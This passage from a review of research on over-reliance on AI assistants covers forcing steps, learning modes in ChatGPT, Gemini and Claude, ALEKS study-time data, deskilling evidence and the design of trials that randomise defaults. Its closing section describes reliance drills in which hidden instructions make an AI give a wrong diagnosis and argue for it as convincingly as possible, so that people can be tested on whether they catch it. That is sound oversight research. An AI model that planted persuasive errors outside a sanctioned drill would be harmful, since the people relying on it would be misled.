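Participants in these trials used forcing steps only briefly. Those in the meal experiment answered 12 scored questions with each design, and those who reviewed plans completed five tasks in about an hour, with a possible bonus for good feedback. An employee who faced the same question before every answer for a year would probably learn the quickest way past it, as drivers did with the buzzers of 1972. The chess players also clicked their button more over the weeks.

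Standards can slip even within a single session. Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations, alone or with explanations, had a lower criterion in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. People without recommendations showed no such decline. The first ten puzzles came with feedback and the last ten did not, which may partly explain the decline. This result shows habituation to recommendations, but no trial here measured habituation to friction.

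Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would annoy people less, slow habituation and avoid most of the harm from doubting right answers. But the system would have to predict its own mistakes, and it would miss the ones it makes with high confidence. The absence of a forcing step might also lull users into assuming an answer is safe.

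Friction may be least effective for the people who most need help. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a short intelligence test were more prone to surrender. The forcing steps in the psychiatric trial failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, only people who do enjoy it got significantly more replacements fully right when the AI was wrong.

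This last result is weaker than it looks, because in the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to remove, the forcing designs helped both groups by similar amounts when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among the others). The people who enjoy thinking also liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the others liked both about equally. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that stricter steps might suit people who are less inclined to think hard.

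Stricter steps won't help people who lack the knowledge to judge the answer. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, although recommendations lowered their standard of evidence as much as they did for people who knew less. A beginner who has to write down a guess before seeing the AI's answer has little reason to trust the guess.

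## What records and surveys of real use show

Researchers chose each person's assistant in the trials, but in ordinary use the company that makes the assistant sets its default behaviour, which a user, parent or school may then change. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each have a mode that guides people towards an answer instead of giving it, but this mode is off by default for adults. Records of study time suggest that many students have done less of the work themselves since ChatGPT appeared. There is less evidence that people have lost ability as a result, and most of it has other possible explanations.

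### The learning modes and who can lock them

According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, users turn study mode on in each chat by typing "@study" or picking it from a menu. They turn it off by deleting a small label from the message box, which on a computer takes one press of the backspace key. The mode doesn't work in temporary chats, Projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), and OpenAI warns that it may sometimes give a direct answer anyway.

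When OpenAI released ChatGPT's study mode, it planned to eventually train the mode's behaviour directly into its main models, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). That could have made the behaviour the default for everyone, but in November 2026 adults still had to select the mode.

Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* describes Gemini's equivalent, Guided Learning, which the user clicks before entering a question. Torney, in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, describes tests of the school version by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Students could easily switch out of Guided Learning, and Gemini would then write full essays or complete homework on request.

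Claude's learning mode has become harder to find. Anthropic first offered it to universities and then, in August 2025, to everyone, as an option called "Learning" in a dropdown menu, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. It is now a "skill", an add-on that users have to find in a marketplace, install and then activate in a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*. Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost interest in the mode, since it removed most of the other built-in styles altogether. But a student who could once turn the mode on with one menu choice now needs about six steps the first time.

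Claude users can also describe the behaviour they want in their standing instructions, which apply to all their conversations. A student who writes "give me hints first" there decides once instead of at every exercise. This is close to the lock that many of the chess players might have welcomed, except that the student can delete the instruction at any time.

| Protection | State if nobody changes anything | What it takes to have it | Step on the ladder |
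|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study mode | Off | Select it in each chat | Opt-in mode |
| Study mode required by a ChatGPT Edu administrator | Off | Nothing from the student | Constraint in ordinary chats |
| Study hours set by a linked parent | Off | Nothing from the teenager | Constraint, until the teenager unlinks the accounts |
| Homework reminders in ChatGPT for Teens | On | Follow the suggestion | Closest to feedback |
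| Gemini Guided Learning | Off | Click it before asking | Opt-in mode |
| Claude's Learning skill | Not installed | Install it, then activate it | Opt-in mode |

Only schools and parents can impose study mode on someone else. In some university workspaces, an administrator can require it, which removes the button for selecting it. In 2025, parents could not lock study mode on, but they can now schedule "study hours" during which a teenager's new chats start in study mode. The schedule is off by default. It also doesn't cover existing conversations, so a teenager may be able to get a plain answer by reopening an earlier chat.

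Parental controls also have a more basic weakness. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked teenager can't change the settings but can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is notified. The controls therefore depend more on the parent's authority than on the software, which may be enough in many families. They also end when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18, often shortly before university.

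The teen version of ChatGPT comes closer to passive protection. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that detect when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to study mode, but its *ChatGPT for Teens* says only that the reminders "may suggest" the mode. The protection starts automatically, but it seems to be only a well-timed suggestion. TechRadar's description of ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers' homework therefore looks too strong.

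The benefit of an opt-in mode depends on how many people select it, and OpenAI's announcement of the teen version gives no figure for study mode. According to the announcement, OpenAI added reminders and schedules a year after launching the mode. It may have done so because too few teenagers were selecting the mode by themselves, or it may have been responding to parents.

Selecting study mode may not be enough either. A tester for Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* used it to study for an imaginary calculus class and got about two pages of dense textbook prose. It did better when the tester told it to slow down and check understanding. Some of the protection is therefore active even inside the mode, because the user has to ask for it, and a beginner is less likely to think of doing so.

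### Defaults that bring the assistant closer

Companies also use defaults to spread AI features. According to Google (2026), Gemini became available by default on 10 August 2026 to students of all ages in Google Classroom, the site where many schools hand out and collect work. It had previously been on by default only for students aged 18 and over. The change applied only to schools that had already given students access to Gemini or its companion Gemini Notebook, and Gemini stayed off wherever an administrator had turned it off. Torney reports that several administrators told the New York Times they learned of the change only after it happened.

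When a student points at an assignment that is due soon, a "Learn with Gemini" option can now appear, offering guided help, study guides, practice quizzes and flashcards. Other prompts include the assignment's title, instructions and materials, so the student doesn't have to copy them. This is probably an improvement for students who want to understand the topic, and it resembles the help that worked at Middlebury, but it also removes a small obstacle for students who just want the assignment finished.

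Administrators can turn off Gemini in Classroom for a whole school or for some groups. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* doesn't describe a way to leave Gemini on but limit students to Guided Learning, so a school that wants students to get hints but not answers would need another way to do that. Google also turns Gemini on by default in Gmail, Docs and other programs for some business and education customers.

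Users cannot turn off the AI in Google Search. AI summaries appear above many search results, and a chatbot called AI Mode is one click away. Google opens AI Mode automatically if a user attaches a photo to a search. In Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, testers used accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15 and gave AI Mode 180 assignments, half of them maths problem sets and half humanities essays, and it completed them all.

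Google told PBS News that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses in the report (*Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*). eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reports that Google also objected that the test prompts did not reflect typical use. That objection may be fair for some of the mental health prompts, which made up a quarter of the tests, but it is weak for homework, because one would expect a tired 15-year-old to upload a worksheet. The result doesn't show how often children do this, and a complete answer isn't necessarily correct.

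Search engines limit what any school can achieve by constraining its AI tools. A school can buy a tutor that gives only hints and lock that setting, but students can still get worksheet answers through a search on the same laptop. A 2026 Common Sense Media survey found that 75% of American teenagers and tweens use the AI answers in search results, which appear by default.

### Developers' rules and the EU AI Act

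A rule about how the model behaves would be more passive than any of these modes, because the user wouldn't have to find it. OpenAI publishes such rules in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The foundation, however, is faithfulness to what people intend, and the Model Spec treats their instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent. So a student who types "answer?" will presumably get an answer, unless something else in the conversation shows that they are trying to learn.

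Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses reliance more directly and accepts the kinds that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude should just write it. If the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, Claude should act differently.

This principle is sensible and avoids the paternalism of withholding answers from everyone. But the model has to work out what the person would endorse, which is often unclear from the wording of a request. Both companies' rules are passive in form, but in practice they mainly protect people who mention that they are learning, which is a small act of self-protection. Published rules also describe intended behavior, and the model may not follow them.

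The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses over-reliance among people who oversee high-risk systems, such as software that marks students' work or ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, and can disregard or reverse that output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

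Most of these legal requirements are active protection, because an overseer who knows about automation bias still has to resist it in every case. Warnings about it had mixed results in the experiments. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With exceptions for some police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule is a constraint, but it only ensures that two people sign off, not that they check carefully.

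The Act also addresses bad decisions more than lost skill. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers could still do the work without the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary homework help.

### Why companies rarely make protection the default

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid a protective default, because users can leave. A student with an essay due at midnight who gets a guiding question from one chatbot can open another in seconds, and so can an adult who just wants an answer.

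Students are also valuable customers because they may keep using whatever they get used to. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* mentions the learning mode alongside a free year of Gemini Pro for students and a $1 billion investment in American education. The free year attracts students regardless of which mode they use, but the learning mode makes the offer easier for a university to welcome.

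The main commercial reason for these protections is that schools and parents approve the products students use, and they care more about what students learn than about how quickly the homework gets done. This probably explains why the real locks are in products where someone other than the person asking the questions makes the decisions. Competition can help too. Anthropic opened its learning mode to everyone within weeks of OpenAI's launch of study mode.

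Protective defaults might reduce engagement less than companies fear. The chess players with the button played fewer games than those without it. But they had all joined to get better at chess, and few people do a worksheet because they want to improve.

A company that acted alone would still take most of the risk. This is the usual argument for a rule that binds every competitor, as the rule on automatic protection in cars did. Users would need to find such a rule tolerable, or lawmakers could end it, as Congress ended the seat belt interlock requirement.

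### Study time on word problems

The largest record of what students did once AI assistants were available comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by McGraw Hill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues, analyses 3.2 million learning interactions on the platform from 2015 to 2025. ALEKS added no AI help of its own after ChatGPT appeared, so students who wanted it had to get it elsewhere.

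The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A word problem about rates or mixtures is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. For a graph problem, the student had to read and manipulate a plot on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot. Changes in students' motivation or in the platform should have affected both kinds, so if time on word problems began to fall relative to time on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI would be the likely reason.

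| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

Time on graph problems stayed stable. High school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems before ChatGPT, so the true effect on them may be a little larger than the table shows.

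The difference between age groups fits what one would expect if students were using AI. Ten-year-olds do more of their work near an adult and have less freedom to open a chatbot. If that is the reason, supervision has been giving them passive protection. (The maths differs by age as well, so this is only a plausible reading.)

A second set of data gives much stronger evidence that students were using AI. It contains 12.2 million response times from an ALEKS test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in maths courses. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it alone. Relative to graph problems, time spent on word problems fell by about 12% in unsupervised tests but didn't change in supervised ones. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker in both settings.

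### Whether those students also learned less

The title's claim about learning is based on far less data. The placement test includes a few randomly chosen questions, which avoids the bias that arises when the software picks questions to suit the student. Supervised tests provided 6,698 answers to these random questions. The odds of solving a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% over eleven quarters. If students used to get 60% of the word problems right, this would mean a drop to about 53%. The plausible range for the fall in odds is 2% to 44%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

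The odds rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues consider this reversal strong evidence that AI caused both changes, because a change in the curriculum or the mix of students should have moved both results in the same direction.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because students who use AI during an unsupervised test will get more word problems right regardless of how their learning has changed. The rise therefore shows that students used AI on the test, but it doesn't explain the fall under supervision. Lost practice could well explain that fall, but so could weaker reading, since word problems require more reading than graph problems. The answers also go back only to 2020, so the comparison period before ChatGPT largely overlaps with the pandemic, when schooling was disrupted.

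The researchers also acknowledge that the students whose study time fell and the students who took the placement test are different populations, so nobody can check whether the people who rushed through practice were the ones who later failed. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which has an interest in how people judge outside AI tools. Still, the result points in the same direction as the randomised trials in which an assistant could do the work that students needed to practise. Together they make some loss of learning likely, though 25% isn't a reliable estimate of its size.

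The ALEKS record is also the clearest evidence of circumvention. The platform gave no AI answers to anyone, the strictest limit it could place on its own behaviour, but large numbers of students apparently got around this by using chatbots elsewhere. Two other protections, both passive, seem to have worked. One was supervision, and the other was the form of the problem, since students couldn't easily paste a graph into a chatbot.

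Rismanchian and colleagues recommend more problems of the second kind, because supervising everyone would be expensive and would burden poorer institutions most. They also warn that which problems belong to each kind keeps changing. An assistant that can read a plot and operate a web page can do the graph problems too, so teachers who rely on such problems for protection will have to keep replacing them.

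### Colonoscopies in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of deskilling. It looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After it was introduced, the doctors did some examinations with the AI and some without.

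The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The estimated drop is six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

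Other things also changed, though. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may have differed too, because the study did not randomly assign them to the two periods. It had no comparison group of similar centres without AI.

These explanations are hard to dismiss because detection was lower than before the AI arrived even in the examinations that used it. In those 734 examinations, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. The patients or the working conditions had therefore probably changed, and if so, part of the six-point drop had nothing to do with skill. The doctors may also have become less watchful in every examination, with or without the AI.

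Even if the AI caused the whole drop, three months seems a short time for doctors with this much experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen. That habit would be just as bad for a patient that day, but a few weeks of regular practice without the AI might reverse it, whereas a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, so although it is a good reason to measure unaided detection routinely, it is weaker evidence that AI has already made doctors worse.

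### What half a million student conversations show

Unlike schools, developers can see how people use their assistants. Anthropic analysed 574,740 student conversations with Claude. According to Fan's summary of the report, about 47% were "Direct", meaning the student gave an instruction, received the output and engaged very little. Anthropic also sorted the conversations by the kind of thinking involved. Creating something new accounted for 39.8% and analysing for 30.2%, far more than simpler work such as recalling facts.

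These figures show that students handed Claude some of the most demanding parts of their work, not just the routine parts. Ibrahim and colleagues were worried about this kind of demanding work when they compared language models with calculators. The logs also cover a very large number of real tasks, unlike an experiment in which paid participants solve fraction problems.

But a log can't show what the student could have done alone. A student who asks for a finished proof may be copying it, or may want to compare it with one they spent an hour on. Long chats may also be a way of learning or of getting Claude to write a better essay for the student. Because the data count conversations rather than users, a few heavy users could account for many of the direct requests. According to Fan, Anthropic says in its report that such labels can't establish an effect on learning. Nobody has yet checked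 whether the direct conversations correspond to the answer-giving that did harm in the trials.

Teachers delegate too. In a companion report on educators, nearly half of the conversations about assessment involved automated grading. A teacher who reads fewer essays has fewer chances to notice that a student's reasoning has weakened.

### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys can capture motives that logs don't record. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of real tasks from 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least once a week. The workers said they had thought critically in about 60% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves.

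In their examples, people described spending less effort on gathering information and producing a first version, and more on checking the AI's output and fitting it to the task. If checking is now most of the job, the skills it requires are the most important ones for an employer to protect.

Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 299 students. Those who trusted AI more and used it more routinely reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework.

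Both surveys' results could mean that AI makes people think less. They could equally mean that people who dislike thinking hard are quicker to trust an AI, as Shaw and Nave found in their experiments. Each participant was also surveyed only once, about both trust and thinking, so a careless or self-critical mood could affect both answers. A worker who thinks less about a routine email may have judged well where to spend effort.

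None of these records or surveys measures whether people have lost ability, which only a test without the assistant can show. Someone who puts less thought into a task for years may still be able to do it, or may wrongly believe they can, much as the students with ordinary GPT-4 in the Turkish trial misjudged what they had learned.

Self-reports can be unreliable even about simple facts of use. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which they looked for signs that a chatbot had done most of a student's work. More than half of the students whose work showed clear signs denied it. Some may have lied, but others may not have regarded what they did as misuse, since students and teachers often don't share a definition of it. In surveys, American high school students also report about as much cheating as they did before ChatGPT, but over roughly the same years,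 the high school students on ALEKS cut their time on word problems by almost a third.

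## How the effect of a default could be measured

A company that makes an assistant could start half of its users in a hints-first mode and know within a week how many had switched it off. It would not know whether the users who started in that mode had learned more, because its records don't include tests of what people can do without the assistant. Researchers who run trials do test this, but usually on only a few hundred people, and often after a single session.

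Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap". Stock is the skill people already have and use, and formation is how they acquire new skill. The largest public usage records cover more than four million conversations, mostly from skilled work, and show what people asked for and received. The trials that test ability each had about a thousand participants at most.

Fan found only two large records that also contain a measure of ability. One comes from the ALEKS platform, which has built-in tests, and the other from a competitive programming site, where contest ratings measure ability. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT have no comparable measure, although students do much of their work with them. Companies are therefore choosing defaults before anyone has measured how they affect ability.

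### Why better output says little about ability

Fan uses a few symbols to keep apart things that people often confuse when they discuss AI and learning.

- Z is the assigned interface, including its defaults. A hints-first assistant and an answers-first assistant are two values of Z.
- A is the thinking the user actually does, such as planning a solution, carrying it out or checking it.
- Y is the output the user produces with the assistant, such as a finished worksheet.
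- K is what the user can do without the assistant. K₀ is the level before a period of use and K₁ the level afterwards, so the change in unaided ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

Suppose Ana and Ben both get an assistant, and their homework marks (Y) each rise from 60% to 90%. Ana asks for a hint when she is stuck and finishes the problem herself. Her score on tests without the assistant rises from 55% to 70%, so her ΔK is +15 points. Ben copies the answers, and his test score falls from 55% to 50%, so his ΔK is −5 points. A school that looked only at homework marks would think the assistant had helped them equally.

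The difference between Z and A also matters for defaults, because a student can respond to every hint with "just tell me", and a student who receives a full solution can cover it up and try the problem first. Some of the studies Fan reviewed randomised Z, but none randomised A. Trials that randomise only Z can show that a hints-first default improves ability without showing that it does so by making people think more. A school can choose a default without knowing why it works, but a designer who wants to improve it needs to know why.

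Measuring A takes a lot of work. For *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), researchers read each student's chats with GPT and noted whether the student had tried the problem first, what they asked for, and how they changed their answer afterwards. Some students with access to GPT never used it, and their results were close to the control group's.

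Software could do this coding for thousands of students, but it needs checking against human judgment. In a pilot, Fan sorted 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking they required, using only the leading verb of each description. On a sample of 100, two human coders agreed well with each other (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but agreement with the verb rule was only 0.49. Software for coding chats could also label every conversation with a hints-first assistant as one in which the student did the thinking, and so measure Z instead of A.

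### A trial that randomises the starting setting

Researchers do not seem to have tested a default that users can switch off, so the trial has to be designed from scratch. It could run as follows.

1. Everyone gets the same assistant, with a hints mode, an answers mode and a visible switch between them.
2. Everyone takes a supervised test without the assistant, which gives K₀.
3. A computer randomly chooses each person's starting mode. Half begin with hints and half with answers.
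4. People use the assistant for their ordinary work for a term and can flip the switch whenever they like.
5. Everyone takes another supervised test without the assistant at the end of the term, and a further one some weeks later. Both include new kinds of problem as well as familiar ones.
6. The researchers compare the two groups as the computer assigned them, including everyone who flipped the switch.

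People who start with answers can opt in to hints, so the trial compares a passive safeguard with an active one that has the same content. It also nearly meets the condition of equal effort, because both groups use the same software and differ only in one stored setting. A third group could start with answers and receive feedback notes like those Maier and colleagues tested, which would compare the default with a stronger active safeguard than a button.

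*Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a writing assistant that a trial of defaults could use as a model. It has a "Teach-me" mode that guides the user and a "Tell-me" mode that writes the text, and the two modes share the same basic instructions. After a switch to guidance, the assistant may explain that it wrote an earlier draft in the other mode, but it must not apologise for the draft or claim that a different assistant wrote it. Such rules matter in a trial because, if the assistant seemed to scold people for switching, the results would reflect its apparent disapproval as well as the default.

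Comparing students by the group they were assigned to means that those who turned the hints off on the first day still count as part of the hints-first group. Leaving them out would probably overstate the default's benefit, because students who keep the hints are probably more diligent and would have scored higher anyway. Comparing students as assigned also shows what happens to a whole school when somebody changes the default setting, which is the practical question.

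Researchers can still estimate the effect on the students whose mode the default changed. If the hints-first group scores 0.07 standard deviations higher and its students are 70 percentage points more likely to use hints, the effect on the students whose mode changed is about 0.07 ÷ 0.7 = 0.1 standard deviations. This assumes that the default didn't affect the scores of students who would have used the same mode in either group.

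The tests in a trial of a default need to be designed as carefully as the assistant. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study. Former GRE question writers wrote two new versions of the test, and the researchers randomly varied which version students took first, so that an easier second test would not be mistaken for learning. A trial of a default could use the same method.

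The later test shows whether a difference lasts. One possible model is André Barcaui's experiment, in which 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days. According to Fan, those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The surprise matters because students who know about a test can revise, which hides how much they had forgotten. Taking a test is also practice, so some students in each group, chosen at random, should skip the end-of-term test and take only the later one.

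Testing students on new kinds of problem shows whether they learned a method or only the exercises. One useful test is to have them find a mistake in a worked solution without help, which also measures how well they can check a solution.

### What to record besides test scores

The switch should record who changed the mode, when, and whether they changed it back. A student who turns the hints off for one evening before a deadline has lost little practice, while one who turns them off in the first week and never turns them back on has had almost none of the default's protection. The trial also has to fix in advance how much effort switching takes, because a switch that takes one click is a different safeguard from one behind three menus, as the water heaters in Baltimore suggest. A larger trial could randomise the effort too.

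Students' use of other tools is harder to track. Those who get hints from the trial's assistant may take their worksheets to a different chatbot, in which case the default has moved the problem elsewhere. Anonymous questionnaires would catch some of this, but students under-report such use. A second sign would be a sudden drop, like the one in the ALEKS record, in the time students spend on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot.

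Hints usually take longer than answers. If the hints-first group scored higher after spending 40% more time on homework, the default might have worked only by adding homework time, which a teacher could do without any software. Reporting the gain per hour as well as the total gain would help show whether extra time explains the higher scores.

Whether a company keeps the default will depend partly on satisfaction, which also affects who stays in the trial. If annoyed students drop out of the hints-first group before the last test, the patient ones remain and the default looks better than it is. The researchers should report how many people each group lost and pay everyone the same to come back. For the same reason, they should exclude people only for what they did before the computer assigned them a mode. The first fraction trial by Liu and colleagues shows what can go wrong otherwise.

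The researchers should also state beforehand what result would count as no useful difference. Northcutt and colleagues treated AI and human tutoring as equivalent if they could be confident enough that the difference was within 0.25 standard deviations. That margin would be too wide here, because a default that raised ability by 0.1 standard deviations could be well worth having and still count as equivalent to no default.

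### How many people the trial needs

Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because effects in ordinary use are likely to be weaker than in trials. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 is two points. That is a small difference for one student, but a default requires almost no resources and initially applies to everyone.

The formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the number of people needed. For two groups of equal size it comes to

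n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For d = 0.1, n is about 1,570.

Opt-outs raise the required n quickly. If 30% of the hints-first group switch the hints off and gain nothing from them, the average effect falls from 0.1 to 0.07, and n rises to about 3,200 because the formula squares the effect. The World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* states the general rule that the sample grows with the inverse square of the difference in take-up between the groups. If 20% of the answers-first group also turn the hints on, that difference falls to 50 percentage points and n rises to about 6,300.

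Even these figures may be optimistic. The people who turn the hints off probably wanted answers most, and so had the most practice to lose. Many who keep the hints might have asked for them anyway. The effect on people who keep the default could therefore be well below 0.1.

Schools may prefer to give whole classes the same starting mode. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) gives a good reason: students in different groups could share AI help. A student who gets only hints could ask a neighbour who gets answers, which would make the two groups more alike. But classmates have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 students from 25 classes.

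The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. Hedges and Hedberg's *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education* puts ρ at roughly 0.15 to 0.25 for American schools. With classes of 25 and ρ at 0.2, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8.

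The test at the start recovers most of this loss by accounting for differences that existed before the trial. In the national mathematics data that Hedges and Hedberg analysed, an earlier test typically left unexplained 10 to 30% of the variation between schools and 25 to 50% of the variation within them. The last two rows of the table assume 20% and 40%.

| Design, for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations | People per group |
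|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the starting mode | 1,570 |
| 30% of the hints-first group opt out | 3,200 |
| 30% opt out, and 20% of the answers-first group turn hints on | 6,300 |
| 30% opt out, whole classes of 25 | 18,600 (about 740 classes) |
| 30% opt out, whole classes of 25, with a test at the start | 4,200 (about 170 classes) |
| 30% opt out, individual students, with a test at the start | 1,150 |

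These are rough figures, since ρ for classes may differ from ρ for schools, and Hedges and Hedberg found that earlier tests explained less in low-achieving schools. Still, one extra test saves more than 14,000 students per group when whole classes take part. (None of the rows allows for people who miss the last test. If a fifth do, each figure rises by a quarter.)

Recruiting 340 classes would be hard. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning in 44 experimental class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term). Classes in its control group got their AI tool a term later, which makes it easier for teachers to agree to a trial. With 44 classes of 25 students and a test at the start, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect would be about 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat larger once people opt out.

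Recruiting individuals is hard too. Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 students and got usable data from 2,383. At that rate, a trial with 3,200 people per group would need almost 190,000 invitations. A company could quickly randomise the starting mode among that many users, but it would still have to persuade them to sit a supervised test.

### Other measures of dependence

Unaided tests are expensive, so researchers often use other measures. Each of them can go up or down for reasons unrelated to lost ability.

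Persistence is one possible measure, usually recorded as the share of problems people skip or the time they spend before giving up. It depends heavily on what people think the researchers want. In a trial with fraction problems from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the instructions encouraged the control group to use paper and pen and take their time, while encouraging the group with the assistant to use it however they liked. That wording could explain some of any difference in skipping between the groups. Giving up can also be sensible, as when a student leaves a hopeless problem to spend the time on one they can solve.

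Research on AI advice more often measures reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decision, which is a form of Y. The studies had 309 participants on average, enough for a two-group comparison to detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. A trial of a default should look for an effect a third that size, about 0.1 standard deviations.

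Thirteen of the studies also counted how often people accepted wrong advice, and eight counted how often they rejected right advice. Both counts are needed to distinguish better judgment from mere suspicion, as signal detection does.

People can also make the same mistake as the AI without relying on it, so newer measures record people's own answers before they see the advice. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of people's right answers that they keep after seeing wrong advice. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of their wrong answers that they correct after seeing right advice.

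These measures are more informative about a single decision, but they can completely miss a loss of ability. Suppose an analyst sees 20 pieces of wrong advice at the start of a year and 20 more at the end. Whenever her own answer is wrong, it happens to match the AI's.

| | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Right answers she keeps | 8 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
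| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 67% |
| Final answers that match the wrong advice | 60% | 90% |

She is exactly as willing as before to stand by a right answer, but she has far fewer of them. Only the top row, which is in effect an unaided test, shows this drop. Relative self-reliance stays the same, and the last row makes her seem more deferential.

Asking people for their own answers before they see the AI's is a cognitive forcing step, so it changes what they do. Of the 22 studies, 20 used this step, so they may find less over-reliance than occurs when people open a chatbot and read the reply.

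Measurement is even harder with chatbots because they seldom give a single piece of advice that a user accepts or rejects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing a user's draft with the final text, tracking how the assistant's suggestions shape a conversation from turn to turn, and recording whether users open the sources. These measures suit real writing better, but they are easy to misread. A student who rewrites the assistant's whole argument in their own words may look more independent than one who writes an original essay and asks the assistant to correct the spelling throughout. Users may also leave the sources unopened because they already know the subject.

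Confidence is easy to measure. Researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer, or what score they expect on a test, and compare this with the result. A good match is called calibration. Someone can be perfectly calibrated on average and still not know which answers to check, for example if they are 70% sure of every answer and get 70% right. Calibration can also stay the same while ability improves, as seems to have happened with the feedback notes.

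### Drills with planted errors

An organisation can also plant mistakes and see who notices. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a routine exercise, much like the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. In one example, a 35-year-old woman is short of breath, and a doctor listening to her heart hears a widely split second heart sound. The AI normally links this sign to a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. For the drill, hidden instructions make it name a narrowed valve instead and justify this wrong answer as convincingly as possible. A medical student passes the drill by reporting the mistake.

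Hunter and colleagues describe how investigators would run such a drill: they choose the kind of mistake to plant, assess the risk, run the drill, check whether it did any harm, and help people who failed. The mistake has to be one that a competent person would avoid without the AI, but not so obvious that everybody sees it. Unannounced drills in real work are the most realistic and the most dangerous. A hospital might let doctors suspend drills during emergencies. For work such as controlling nuclear weapons, drills should take place only in a separate training environment.

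Unlike the other reliance measures, drills can take place during ordinary work, which is a great advantage. They also keep working as assistants improve, because an organisation can plant errors to test whether anyone is still checking, even when real errors are too rare to show this.

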